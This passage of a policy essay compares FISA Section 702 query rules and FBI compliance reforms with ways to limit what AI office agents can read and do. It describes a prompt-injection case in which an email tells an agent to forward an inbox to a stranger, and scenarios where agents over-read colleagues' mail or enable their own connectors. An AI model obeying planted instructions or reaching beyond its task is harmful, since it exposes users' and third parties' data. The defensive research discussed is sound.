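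The missing records also affect the FBI's published figures. The FBI reported 5,518 US person queries for the year to November 2024, down from 57,094 the year before. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) points out that the 2024 figure leaves out uses of the filter and argues that the true number is probably unknowable. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, but it does not show that there was no real decline. Nobody has published how often FBI staff used the filter or when they started, so the earlier figures may leave out some uses too.

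The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 at NSD's direction. It then rebuilt the system to do the same job, but with each selection recorded as a query and the usual prompts asking the agent for reasons. NSD judged the new version lawful, and the FBI restored the filter later that year.

### What is known about the March 2026 ruling

The court's secret ruling of March 17, 2026 reportedly deals with similar filters at several agencies. Officials have confirmed very little of this, and most of the detail comes from newspapers.

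The closest thing to an official account is a set of unclassified talking points that a news site obtained. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that, according to the talking points, the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies" and the government had until April 16 to appeal or correct them. The talking points do not describe the capabilities, but one of Nextgov/FCW's own anonymous sources said the judge was concerned about filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data.

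The New York Times is the only source for the court's legal reasoning. It reported that the court sees narrowing results to an American's communications as effectively turning a search about a foreign target into a US person query, and that the agencies must redesign their tools. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed this. A passage of the Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026) says the agencies made the tools "to allow analysts to process messages". The Times also reported that the Justice Department was appealing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

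The Brennan Center goes further, writing that the FBI used another filter after the first one was switched off, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that violations are continuing. That may be right, but its summary relies on press accounts from the Times and the Washington Post.

If the Times is right about the reasoning, the court has adopted a broader test than NSD used in 2025. NSD relied on the technical fact that the participants filter sent a new search to the raw data. An engineer could avoid that search by loading all of the officer's messages first and sorting them on the user's own screen. A test based on whether the tool singles out an American would cover both designs.

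### Whether a query needs its own warrant

The definition of a query would matter even more if each query about an American needed a warrant. The main case on whether a warrant is needed concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a US permanent resident. In 2011 the government arrested him at a New York airport and accused him of trying to support a terrorist organization. After he pleaded guilty, prosecutors disclosed that some of the evidence derived from Section 702, and a judge let him withdraw the plea. He failed to have the evidence excluded, then pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal.

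In *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit largely upheld the collection of Hasbajrami's messages but sent the case back for a closer look at the queries. The court reasoned that a query about an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must itself be reasonable. One of its arguments was that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to search its contents. It was also concerned about the size of the Section 702 store and about agencies searching it long after collection.

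In December 2024, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the government had needed a warrant for its queries in the case, as Marquis (2025) reported in *District Court Judge Rules FISA 702 Queries Required Warrant*. It was the first ruling of its kind, and a declassified version appeared the following month. She nevertheless refused to exclude the evidence, because the officials had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood. The appeals court heard arguments on April 28, 2026 (ACLU, 2026).

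The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court takes the opposite view. It assesses the program as a whole and has found that the rules on targeting, querying and minimization together protect Americans well enough without a separate constitutional test for each query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, defends this approach by arguing that a phone can reveal a person's whole life, while the Section 702 databases hold only what people exchanged with foreign intelligence targets.

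That is a good answer for an American who once emailed a target about an invoice. It is less convincing for someone whose husband or business partner is a target, since the store may hold years of correspondence between them. It is also of little help to a firm with an AI agent, because an employee's mailbox is much more like the phone than like a collection that analysts assembled target by target.

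### When only a machine has looked

Agencies also run programs over their data before anyone queries it. In 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved NSA rules that exclude "processing" from the definition of a query. Processing includes any machine-initiated action designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. The exclusion ends when a program presents information to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it with no person involved. The court's example of affirmative use was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list.

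A year later the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives but returns nothing until an analyst chooses to include the tool in a query. The court considered such processing much less intrusive than human reading, and possibly good for privacy. One NSA system, for instance, automatically produces smaller datasets that are less likely to contain information about Americans.

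The Texas note turns this reasoning into a general test of "human observability". It argues that information inside an automated system is inert until some action makes it observable outside. This seems right for a program that only sorts messages by date. But the same FBI system had standing alerts that automatically labeled stored communications, and its deletion software could treat a labeled item as reviewed. The FBI might therefore keep the item longer than the rules allowed, even though nobody had seen it. The court thought the harm from one such alert was probably small, but the labels affected people's data without making any of it observable.

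On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyze data automatically. Police in Hesse were using a platform built on software from the US company Palantir to connect records from separate databases. The court held that automated analysis intrudes on people's right to control information about themselves in two ways. It uses data already collected for a new purpose, and it can produce new knowledge about people, which is a separate intrusion.

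The severity of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. A simple comparison is less intrusive than an open-ended search for patterns, particularly by a system that learns. The court held that the more serious forms are allowed only to protect especially important interests, such as life, and only when there is a sufficiently specific danger. It found both states' provisions unconstitutional because they set too few limits. Hesse could keep applying its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 while it rewrote its law.

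The American approach depends on when somebody sees or uses the information, while the German approach depends on what the software can infer from it. The German approach is more realistic for agents, since a model can draw a damaging conclusion from messages that look harmless individually. But the German judgment is about the law that authorizes a system. It doesn't define a unit that an auditor could count, and a firm could apply it mainly by deciding which data stores an assistant may combine.

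### The steps inside an agent's task

The table below takes a rule that covers queries, in the sense of the US statute, and applies it to the office assistant.

| Step | What happens | Does the query rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | A program organizes all the mail in advance to make it searchable | No, if the firm treats this as processing |
| Retrieval | The assistant searches for a term and gets matching messages | Yes |
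| Reading into context | The surrounding program copies messages into the context window | Only where a search term produced them |
| Summarizing | The model condenses what is in the window | No, because it retrieves nothing new |
| Inference | The model works out something that no message states | No, for the same reason |
| Memory | The assistant saves a note for later tasks | Not when it saves the note, and later only if the rule covers the notes as well as the mailbox |

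Indexing deserves more attention than it gets in this scheme. A traditional index lists each word and the documents that contain it. Newer search systems also use a language model to turn every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same with the request and return the messages whose numbers are most similar. A search for "people who may be about to resign" could return a colleague's messages even if he never wrote "resign" and the search didn't name him.

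Rules that depend on the search term may not cover a search by description. The FBI, for example, requires a written reason and a lawyer's approval when a term identifies an American. A description can lead to the same person, but the software that triggers the approval request may not flag it as an identifier.

Another gap arises when an assistant reads more material into its context without using a new search term. After one proper search, it may open the rest of a thread, the attachments and then the folder where the thread was filed. A human analyst can browse this way too but soon gets tired, whereas an agent can open a thousand messages because one of them might be relevant.

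The query rule does not restrict what the assistant does with messages once they are in its context window. Suppose the assistant has read that the colleague is never free on Thursdays, that he claimed for parking at a hospital, and that he asked how sick pay works. It may conclude that he is seriously ill. An auditor with the search log would find three ordinary messages and no query about anyone's health. To prevent disclosure of that conclusion, the firm needs a separate rule about what the assistant may infer or pass on.

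### The argument over prompts

In early 2026, newspapers reported that the AI company Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would let the NSA use its model on classified material collected under FISA. The civil liberties group Restore the Fourth responded in *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) that prompts could make the query rules obsolete. It imagines an analyst who asks a model for every communication that is more likely than not to contain evidence of terrorism. In its view, the analyst would not have to log or justify the prompt as they would a query. Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) likewise argues that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans.

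Restore the Fourth overstates the legal gap. A prompt that causes a system to find and return stored communications seems to fit the statutory definition of a query, even if the interface calls it something else. If so, the terrorism prompt would fail the FBI's standard, because it rests on no specific facts and does little to exclude irrelevant messages. The group also inferred from news about contract talks that the models would take in the whole database, but the reports it quotes do not establish this.

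Its practical concern is better founded. The participants filter also met the definition of a query, yet the FBI ran it without recording its use. Even if everyone agreed that the terrorism prompt was a query, the approval and audit rules for US person queries might not apply to it, because it names nobody. Most of the people in the results could still be Americans.

The Texas note reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the present law. It questions whether current AI systems could supply the factual basis for a query without first looking at the protected data, which would mean human analysts had to start every query. This seems too strict. Analysts routinely use the results of one lawful query to justify the next. An agent could also write down its reason before each search, though it is harder to decide whether that reason should be believed.

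Restore the Fourth wants Congress to count it as a query, for both reporting and warrants, each time a model processes an American's communications. That would close the gap for prompts that name nobody. But a model has to process every message to build an index that can be searched by meaning, so the government would need warrants for the Americans whose messages it held before it knew who they were. The proposal would come close to banning language models from the data. Some supporters may want that, but Congress could require a record of each message a model reads without requiring a warrant for it.

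### A question about a late contract

Suppose a project manager asks the office assistant, "Why did the harbor contract finish three weeks late?" The request names nobody and has an obvious business purpose.

The assistant searches for the contract, reads 600 messages and finds that nine orders waited for the same purchasing manager's signature. To find out why, it searches for her email address over the six months of the project and reads another 2,400 messages. These include a request for shorter hours, a discussion with her union representative and several notes to her sister about medical treatment. The assistant then answers that nine orders were held up in purchasing.

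What an auditor would find depends on what the firm decided to count:

| Unit | Record of the task |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One question about a contract |
| Searches | Two, one of them for the purchasing manager's address |
| Messages read by the model | 3,000, of which 2,400 came from the search for her |
| Answers | One, which does not name her |

An auditor who saw only the prompt and the answer would have no reason to look further. The list of searches is much more useful, but only if it includes every way of selecting a person. If the assistant had picked her from a list of participants in the first 600 messages, and the firm treated that as sorting, the record would omit that step, just as the FBI's count omitted its filter, and would show only a single search about a contract.

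The assistant had a legitimate reason to look at her messages, since her approvals did delay the work, but its search was poorly designed. If it had searched for her address together with the nine order numbers, it might have answered the question from thirty messages without opening the ones to her sister.

A firm could therefore record every message that enters the context window and require a reason whenever the assistant singles out a person the request did not name. It could also check the results, because a search by meaning may single someone out without using their name. Here, 80 percent of the messages came from a search for one unnamed employee, and a program could pause the task long before the share got that high. The threshold would need some care, because a department head who is copied on everything would trigger it constantly, while a single message about a colleague's illness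 would never reach it.

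## Default settings and narrow permissions

That kind of pause comes only after the assistant has opened a good deal of somebody's mail. Before a task starts, a firm can also limit what the assistant can search. The FBI's experience suggests that such limits matter a great deal, because many of its improper searches came from a default setting that staff had not noticed.

### The setting that searched everything

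For years, FBI staff could search Section 702 data through the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), which searched many of the bureau's databases at once. Until mid-2021, both DIVS and the FBI's main system for FISA data included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Someone who only wanted to know whether a name appeared in an old case file would therefore also search intercepted communications by default.

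Witnesses told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the FBI chose this default so that staff would be less likely to miss a warning of an attack. That makes sense if an unnecessary search has no drawbacks, and it had none for the person searching. But NSD's audits found many improper queries by people who had not meant to search Section 702 data and did not know they had, so they could hardly have had a factual basis for doing so.

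On orders from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI reversed the default in DIVS in June 2021 and in its main system that August, so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data. It also added a reminder for users who left the data out, in case they had forgotten. In September 2023, the bureau removed all FISA data from DIVS so that users could not include it by mistake or out of habit.

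The inspector general found that the switch to opt-in had "a major impact" and eliminated most of the accidental queries. In the FBI's internal audits, 82 percent of sampled queries met the query standard in the year to March 2021, before the change, and 96 percent did between July 2021 and March 2022, after it. However, the second audit tested three reforms together: the new default, lawyers' approval for large batches of searches, and new training. Both samples also included searches of FISA data from outside Section 702. The audits are good evidence that the package worked, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the default.

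### What the query counts can show

The FBI's published counts of US person queries fell steeply over the same period. The table gives the figure for each year, running from December to November. The last figure comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

| Year to November | US person queries | Changes during the year |
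|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Section 702 data still included by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Opt-in from June and August; approval for large batches from June |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of opt-in; new training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New disciplinary rules in June; data removed from DIVS in September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA in force from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under RISAA |

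The count fell by 86 percent between 2020 and 2022. It fell by 96 percent between 2021 and 2022, but 2021 is a poor baseline because the FBI ran huge batches of searches in the first half of that year for a single investigation into foreign hackers who were trying to break into US infrastructure. Those batches account for the vast majority of the increase from 2020 to 2021.

In April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the switch to opt-in the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The court compared three months after the change with a three-month period earlier in 2021, when the hacking investigation may have inflated the count. The batch rule had also started in June. Still, the new default probably explains much of the decline, because it applied to every search, while the batch rule at first covered only batches of 100 or more.

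Opt-in is a less likely explanation for the drop from 57,094 to 5,518, since it was already two years old by then. Removing the data from DIVS may have contributed. But in the same month the FBI extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to every batch and began requiring written reasons before a search instead of after, and RISAA followed seven months later. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), lists a 94 percent drop between 2022 and 2025 among the FBI's improvements since RISAA. More than half of that drop, 62,289 of 111,970 queries, came before December 2023, months before RISAA.

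The count rose again in 2025, by 1,895. The Record reported that the FBI gave no reason in its letter to Congress. Part of the explanation may be searches for evidence that prosecutors had to preserve or disclose in court cases, which ODNI reports rose from 113 to 1,081. That increase is about half the overall rise, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because only the figure for evidence searches includes repeated searches for the same term. The rise in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that FBI staff had become less careful.

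The counts also miss some searches about Americans, because they leave out uses of the participants filter and depend on staff labeling queries correctly. In 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 mislabeled queries, and in over 90 percent of them the user had failed to mark an American's identifier as such. That error is small beside the 2021 total, but one of the same size would have mattered a lot in 2022. A check after RISAA found the same mistake in only 0.6 percent of the queries that staff had labeled as not about Americans.

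None of these problems is large enough to cast doubt on the decline itself. But the counts cannot show whether the searches that stopped were useless, and some FBI and Justice Department staff doubt that they were.

### Narrowing what an agent can reach

An assistant connected to all of a firm's systems is in much the same position as a DIVS user in 2020. If it searches for a colleague's name to find out when he is free, it may also get his salary and his sick leave. The obvious fix is to leave the connectors to payroll and personnel files switched off until a task needs them. (A connector is the link that lets an agent use a particular service.)

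The FBI's opt-in worked because people who didn't want Section 702 data had no reason to select it. An agent that can turn on its own connectors may do so whenever more data might help, or because it is following a planted instruction. The employee or ordinary code must therefore control the switch, and the model must have no access to it.

This applies least privilege, the security principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The usual tool is an access token, a credential that the agent's software presents to a service in place of the employee's password. The token has scopes, which list what the holder may do, and often an expiry time. For the client meeting, the firm might issue a token that lets the agent read calendars and send invitations, and that expires after ten minutes.

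A ten-minute lifetime limits the damage if somebody steals the token, but it does not restrict what the agent reads in that time. Scopes can also be too broad. If the only scope for reading mail covers the whole mailbox, the assistant cannot look up the client's preference for mornings without also gaining access to the invoice dispute.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) presents a least-privilege design, but its privileged token opens every tool by default, although developers can mark some tools as sensitive. For protection, the design relies on an alert when untrusted data is about to feed into a privileged tool call or the final answer. This should help against planted instructions, but it would not stop an assistant from opening the payroll folder in a misguided effort to be thorough.

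In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a simple restriction on an agent's tools. Before each task, a model chose the tools it expected the agent to need, and the software removed the rest. This blocked fewer attacks than the researchers' own system, which also checked the details of each call, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Tool removal can't separate a tool's legitimate uses from its harmful ones, so it must block both or allow both. An assistant that needs to send one invitation, for example, gets the ability to write to anyone.

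An earlier design, AirGapAgent (2024), by Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues, narrowed the data instead. A separate component passes the agent only the information its task requires. In the meeting example, that component would read the thread and pass on only that the client prefers mornings and that the colleague is unavailable on Thursday. The assistant could not mention the hospital in the invitation because it would never have received that detail.

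Software still reads the whole thread under this design, but fewer details reach the part of the system that writes to outsiders. The component also has to judge relevance correctly. If it leaves out the client's remark that he will be in Tokyo that week, the assistant cannot detect the omission. As Shi and colleagues point out, AirGapAgent does not control what an agent does beyond its access to data. An assistant with only two facts could still send them to the wrong person.

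### From a request to a refused tool call

Progent is one of the systems that derive a policy from each request. A language model drafts the policy from the request and a list of available tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments (the details of a call, such as the recipient of a message). An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the rules. It applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

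In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a particular email says. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

| Tool call | Decision | Change to the policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the email by its sender and subject | Allowed, as the only call the first policy permits | Adds reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack, once someone approves |
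| Look up the user's Slack name | Allowed | Limits Slack messages to that name, automatically |
| Read the 20 most recent emails | Allowed | None, despite the planted instruction |
| Email the inbox to the stranger | Refused, because no rule permits sending email | None |
| Post the summary to the user's Slack account | Allowed | None needed |

After the refusal, the program sends the agent an error message with the reason and a reminder of the original task, so the agent can finish the summary.

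The difficult part is updating the policy. The model that drafts an update has to read the results of earlier calls, so a planted instruction could persuade it to add permission to send email. Progent therefore checks each update with a program that does not depend on the model's judgment. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

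A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would refuse. If one exists, the update is an expansion and needs approval, however convincing the text that led to it.

The agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, but this guarantee covers only calls that pass through Progent's checker. Users can install Progent as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools without changing the agent's code, but then it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. The FBI's participants filter bypassed the query rules in a similar way. A firm can also set permanent rules, such as a ban on opening payroll files, that override the policy for any one task.

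Other systems produce their rules differently. In *DRIFT* (2025), a model lists the shortest series of tool calls that would complete the task, with a checklist for each call's arguments. The checklist also records dependencies between calls, so it could require an invitation to go to an address found by an earlier search. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, which helps developers generate policies for agents that operate a computer as a person would, and improve those policies with feedback from use. The paper acknowledges that CSAgent still needs an automated test of whether its policies are complete, and that generating them from the source code of graphical applications may hinder adoption.

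### Security gained and tasks lost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the data. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and the researchers thought a person would struggle to tell them apart too.

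For these results, the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, which makes them more impressive. The first policy without updates cut the AgentDojo attack success rate to 2.5 percent, and having a human review that policy and every expansion cut it to zero. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now old and was easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. Newer models may therefore gain less in absolute terms, although Progent still cut successful attacks on Sonnet 4 by more than 90 percent.

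The GPT-4o agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, and some other models completed slightly fewer. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, found a clearer loss of usefulness with Conseca, which also has a model write a policy for each task and uses ordinary code to enforce it. They gave an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro 20 tasks with files and email, such as backing up important files, and averaged the results over five runs.

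| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Refused inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Nothing that changes a file or sends a message | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca's policy for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent completed two fewer tasks with Conseca, a loss of one in seven of those it could complete without it. The policies sometimes blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and this basic agent could not find another way. A more capable agent would probably lose fewer tasks. The security evidence is thin because it rests on a single planted email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding when the user had asked for something else, such as sorting mail, and allowed it when the user had asked the agent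 to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

One of Conseca's examples shows how a policy can go wrong. The user, Alice, asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent write only to addresses at her company, which is sensible, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line. If a colleague wrote to her under the subject "Server room flooding", the agent could not reply under the same subject. Ordinary code enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. Conseca attaches a plain-language reason to each rule so that the user or an auditor can spot such mistakes.

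The more serious weakness for purpose limitation is that neither study measured how much the agents read. Shi and colleagues allowed commonly used, non-sensitive tools for reading data in every AgentDojo task. Even the strictest policy in the Conseca test blocked only actions that changed something. An agent could therefore score perfectly on security while reading all 2,400 of the purchasing manager's messages to explain a late contract. Progent can restrict reading, as its first policy does in the Slack example, but its published success rates don't show how well an agent would work under such limits.

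Both systems also rely on the user being honest, so neither would detect a manager who presents a question about a colleague's health as a scheduling question.

### When the agent cannot know what it will need

The main objection to narrow permissions is that people often find out what they need by searching. Tsai and Bagdasarian admit that Conseca has this problem. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, a policy written before anyone opens the email cannot account for them. Nobody knew that the harbor contract had stalled in purchasing until the assistant had read 600 messages. The FBI's old default rested on the same argument, since staff cannot know that intercepted communications contain a warning until they search them.

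Progent proposes staged access, in which the agent starts with little access and requests more as the task develops. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If each employee used the agent for five tasks a day, with two updates per task, that rate would mean about three approval requests per employee in a working week, which seems tolerable.

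An office that restricted what its assistant could read would probably see more permission expansions than the benchmark did. Many of the benchmark's tasks state their goals clearly, while real requests are often vague. The benchmark's agents could also use common reading tools without a task-specific rule, so a wider search often would not have required an expansion. If the office required approval each time the assistant searched a new person's mail, expansions could be much more common than the benchmark's 6 percent.

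Staged access would still have helped with the late contract. The first policy might have allowed searches for the contract's name. A search for the purchasing manager's address would have counted as an expansion of access, so the software would have paused before the assistant opened any of her 2,400 messages. The reviewer could then have insisted on the narrower search by order number.

The solver can establish that the new search is wider, but a person has to decide whether it is justified. The project manager who posed the question is the obvious person to ask, but he has little reason to refuse, because he wants an answer and the mail being searched is not his.

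Waiting for approval also takes time, and a task may sit unfinished while the employee is in a meeting. The firm could refuse all expansions automatically, which gave the best security of Progent's fully automatic settings, but then the agent in the Slack example could never have posted the summary. Automatic approval avoids the delay, and in the tests it produced better security than a policy that never changed, because the updates also removed permissions the agent no longer needed. But it would let the assistant read more mail whenever the model predicted that it might help.

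A better arrangement would vary the rule with the data, as Progent allows for individual tools. The assistant could have free access to shared project folders, need approval to search a named person's mail, and have no access to payroll. Similarly, FBI staff can now search ordinary case files without searching Section 702 data, which they must separately choose to include.

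## Written reasons and approval before access

Before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, an FBI employee must now write down the reason and, except in emergencies, get a lawyer to approve the search. The FBI required neither step in 2018. It added them over the next six years, often because auditors had found that staff could satisfy or avoid earlier requirements without thinking about whether a search was proper.

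### One reason for thousands of searches

Many of the worst violations came from batch jobs. DIVS, the FBI's multi-database search system, let a user run a long list of search terms at once with a single justification. If that justification was bad, every search on the list broke the rules.

In one case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the grounds that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recorded in April 2022 that the Justice Department's National Security Division found sufficient ties to foreign influence activities for only eight of the identifiers. The analyst may well have been right about the campaign, but that was no reason to expect any particular donor to appear in the communications of a foreign intelligence target.

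The search for 133 people arrested around the protests of June 2020 had the same flaw. Staff ran it to find out whether the FBI held any damaging counterterrorism information on them, but knew of no specific link to terrorism. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, FBI staff ran similar searches on people they suspected of taking part. One analyst ran three batches of searches for foreign influence without any sign of it. Another searched for 13 suspects and later could not remember why, since she had put thousands of names through FBI systems. NSD found that all these searches failed the query standard.

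The FBI also ran searches on members of Congress. Few details are public, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General lists these searches among the violations of 2020 and 2021. One of the searches, along with several involving US government employees, led the Justice Department to require special approval for politically sensitive queries.

After an internal FBI audit and NSD's follow-up, the government reported more than 278,000 improper queries of FISA data, including queries of data from outside Section 702. Few of the people responsible seem to have meant any harm. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, found no evidence of willful misuse for political purposes in its *Review of FISA Section 702 and Recommendations for Reauthorization* (2023). The Justice Department had identified only three incidents of intentional misconduct among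 millions of queries, though the true number may be higher because auditors cannot easily prove intent. If most violations came from people who thought a bulk search was prudent, a rule that made them stop and think could prevent many violations, but it would not stop people willing to lie about their reasons.

The FBI has needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries since June 2021, and for all batches since September 2023. Its lawyers approved 170 batch jobs in the year to February 2023 and 27 in the year to May 2025. The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews every batch job. Between 2019 and 2021 it found tens of thousands of queries in these jobs that failed the standard, and since September 2023 it has found two.

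Approval is especially efficient for batch jobs because a lawyer can prevent thousands of bad searches by reading one request. FBI witnesses attributed part of the decline in batch jobs to the approval rule, which suggests that some staff stopped requesting approval.

### Four versions of the written reason

In 2018 the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required a written reason for searches about Americans, but the FBI did not. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court favored a proposal from its outside advisers that FBI staff give a written reason before seeing the results, and expected a single sentence to be enough in many cases. The FBI took five years to develop a version of this requirement that staff could not easily avoid.

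| Start | What the FBI required for a search about an American | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | No written reason | Auditors often could not tell why someone had run a search |
| 2019 | A reason before viewing the content, usually from a drop-down menu | The menu offered broad categories instead of facts about the search |
| Autumn 2021 | A reason in the user's own words before viewing the content | Some staff found ways to open the content without entering a reason |
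| September 2023 | A reason in the user's own words before running the search | Staff can still write a poor reason, but the old work-arounds no longer help |

The menu had options such as "a person in contact with a target". That option would have covered both the turbine engineer whom a foreign intelligence officer had arranged to meet and the officer's dentist. A user could choose it with one click, without recalling any facts. If the FBI agent instead had to write a specific reason, such as that the officer named the engineer in a particular message, an auditor could look up the message.

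The menu lasted about two years, partly because its failure was hard to detect. The Justice Department suspended in-person reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic, which, according to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, delayed the discovery that the FBI's mandatory training of autumn 2019 had not fixed its query problems.

The move to free text left gaps. One system let users skip it for searches they marked as seeking only evidence of a crime, until the FBI closed that gap at the end of March 2022. Another system could not record reasons at all, so the FBI told its users to enter them on a separate website. That step is easy to forget once people have what they wanted, and users' failure to complete it became what the court's opinion calls a "systemic compliance issue". The FBI eventually removed the Section 702 data from that system.

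The share of NSD-reviewed queries that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year from April 2024. NSD and the inspector general believe that the written reason contributed to this drop by making staff think through the standard before each search.

That is plausible, but other reforms arrived within months of the free-text box, and the inspector general did not try to isolate the effect of any one. The samples also changed, because NSD read only a selection of the queries that the FBI had labeled as being about an American in earlier years, but read all of them in the last period. One audit in 2021 concentrated on sensitive queries and the period around a high-profile event. If those queries count toward the 9.4 percent, that figure probably overstates the ordinary error rate for the year.

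### What auditors found in 9,089 searches

NSD reviewed roughly 9,089 searches about Americans from the first year under RISAA, counting repeated searches for the same term, and judged 127 (1.4 percent) noncompliant.

| What went wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| The user mistyped the search term | 37 |
| The user searched more broadly than the approval allowed | 13 |
| The user lacked enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
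| **Total that failed the query standard** | **68** |
| The user did not get a lawyer's approval | 49 |
| The user had a lawyer's approval but not the Deputy Director's | 7 |
| The user wrote an inadequate reason | 3 |
| **Total that met the standard but broke another rule** | **59** |

A search for a mistyped address fails the standard because the FBI has no facts about whoever uses that address. In most of the overly broad searches, the user forgot to apply a limit, such as a particular case file, that a lawyer had set when approving the search. Nearly half of the searches made without a lawyer's approval took place in the first two months of the new rule.

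Only 18 searches, or about one in 500, resembled the violations of earlier years. In most of the 18, the FBI could not connect the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power.

Most of the 68 failures therefore arose between the approval and the search. The approval form is separate from the search system, so the user gets a signature and then types the term again, along with the approver's name and the date. FBI and NSD staff would like to build the form into the search system, but it is too old. Software for an AI agent could avoid the problem by showing the approver the exact tool call and then running that call unchanged. The software should also verify the approval, because an agent that only had to enter an approver's name could make one up.

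The inspector general warned that one year was too short to conclude that the FBI's problems were over, and relied on NSD's judgment of each query. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, raises a more serious objection in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*. She told the Senate that the unrecorded searches through the participants filter leave both the total and the true violation rate unknown. She is right, because nearly every use of the filter to find an American probably broke the rules on reasons and approval. Those uses would all add to the 127.

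### Lawyers and the Deputy Director

RISAA lets either a supervisor or a lawyer approve an ordinary search about an American, but the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to do it. In a field office, the office's own lawyer usually gives the approval. Witnesses told the inspector general that lawyers generally answer on time. Staff can skip the approval if the search could help prevent death or serious injury.

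Searches about elected officials, candidates, political organizations and journalists need approval from a senior lawyer and the FBI's Deputy Director. Paul Abbate, who was Deputy Director until January 2025, said he considered whether each search was necessary as well as whether it was lawful. He sent some requests back to be narrowed and refused several, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered two or three refusals.

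The FBI doesn't track requests that the Deputy Director turns down, so nobody can calculate how often he refuses. This gap is strange, because refusals would show where staff and leadership disagree about the rule. NSD found no sensitive searches in the first year under RISAA that failed the query standard. But approval was slow, and some requests were pending for weeks or months.

The process can also fail through inattention. One employee correctly marked seven searches on the approval form as involving the media. The lawyer approved them but did not mention that the Deputy Director had to approve them too. The employee then ran all seven without marking them as sensitive in the search system. A program that compared the form with the search would have stopped the searches.

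A low refusal rate can mean that staff ask only when they have good reasons, or that the approver signs whatever arrives. There is some evidence for the first explanation at the FBI, but only because NSD, which had no part in the approvals, reviews the searches afterward. It found inadequate facts in only 18.

Approval requirements can also deter people from running useful searches. Some FBI witnesses thought that the form, the written reason and the later audit questions had this effect on colleagues, especially since many searches return nothing. None of the witnesses who ran searches admitted to being deterred themselves. Since June 2023, one medium-sized field office has gone further than the law requires by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval even for searches about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find this too burdensome, and its agents and analysts liked having a record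 that protected them.

### The court order nobody requested

Goitein says the FBI never complied with the 2018 court-order rule for purely criminal searches in the six years it was in force. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described several breaches. In June 2021, for example, the FBI searched for someone it was investigating over the Capitol attack and read the results without an order. It made no further use of them.

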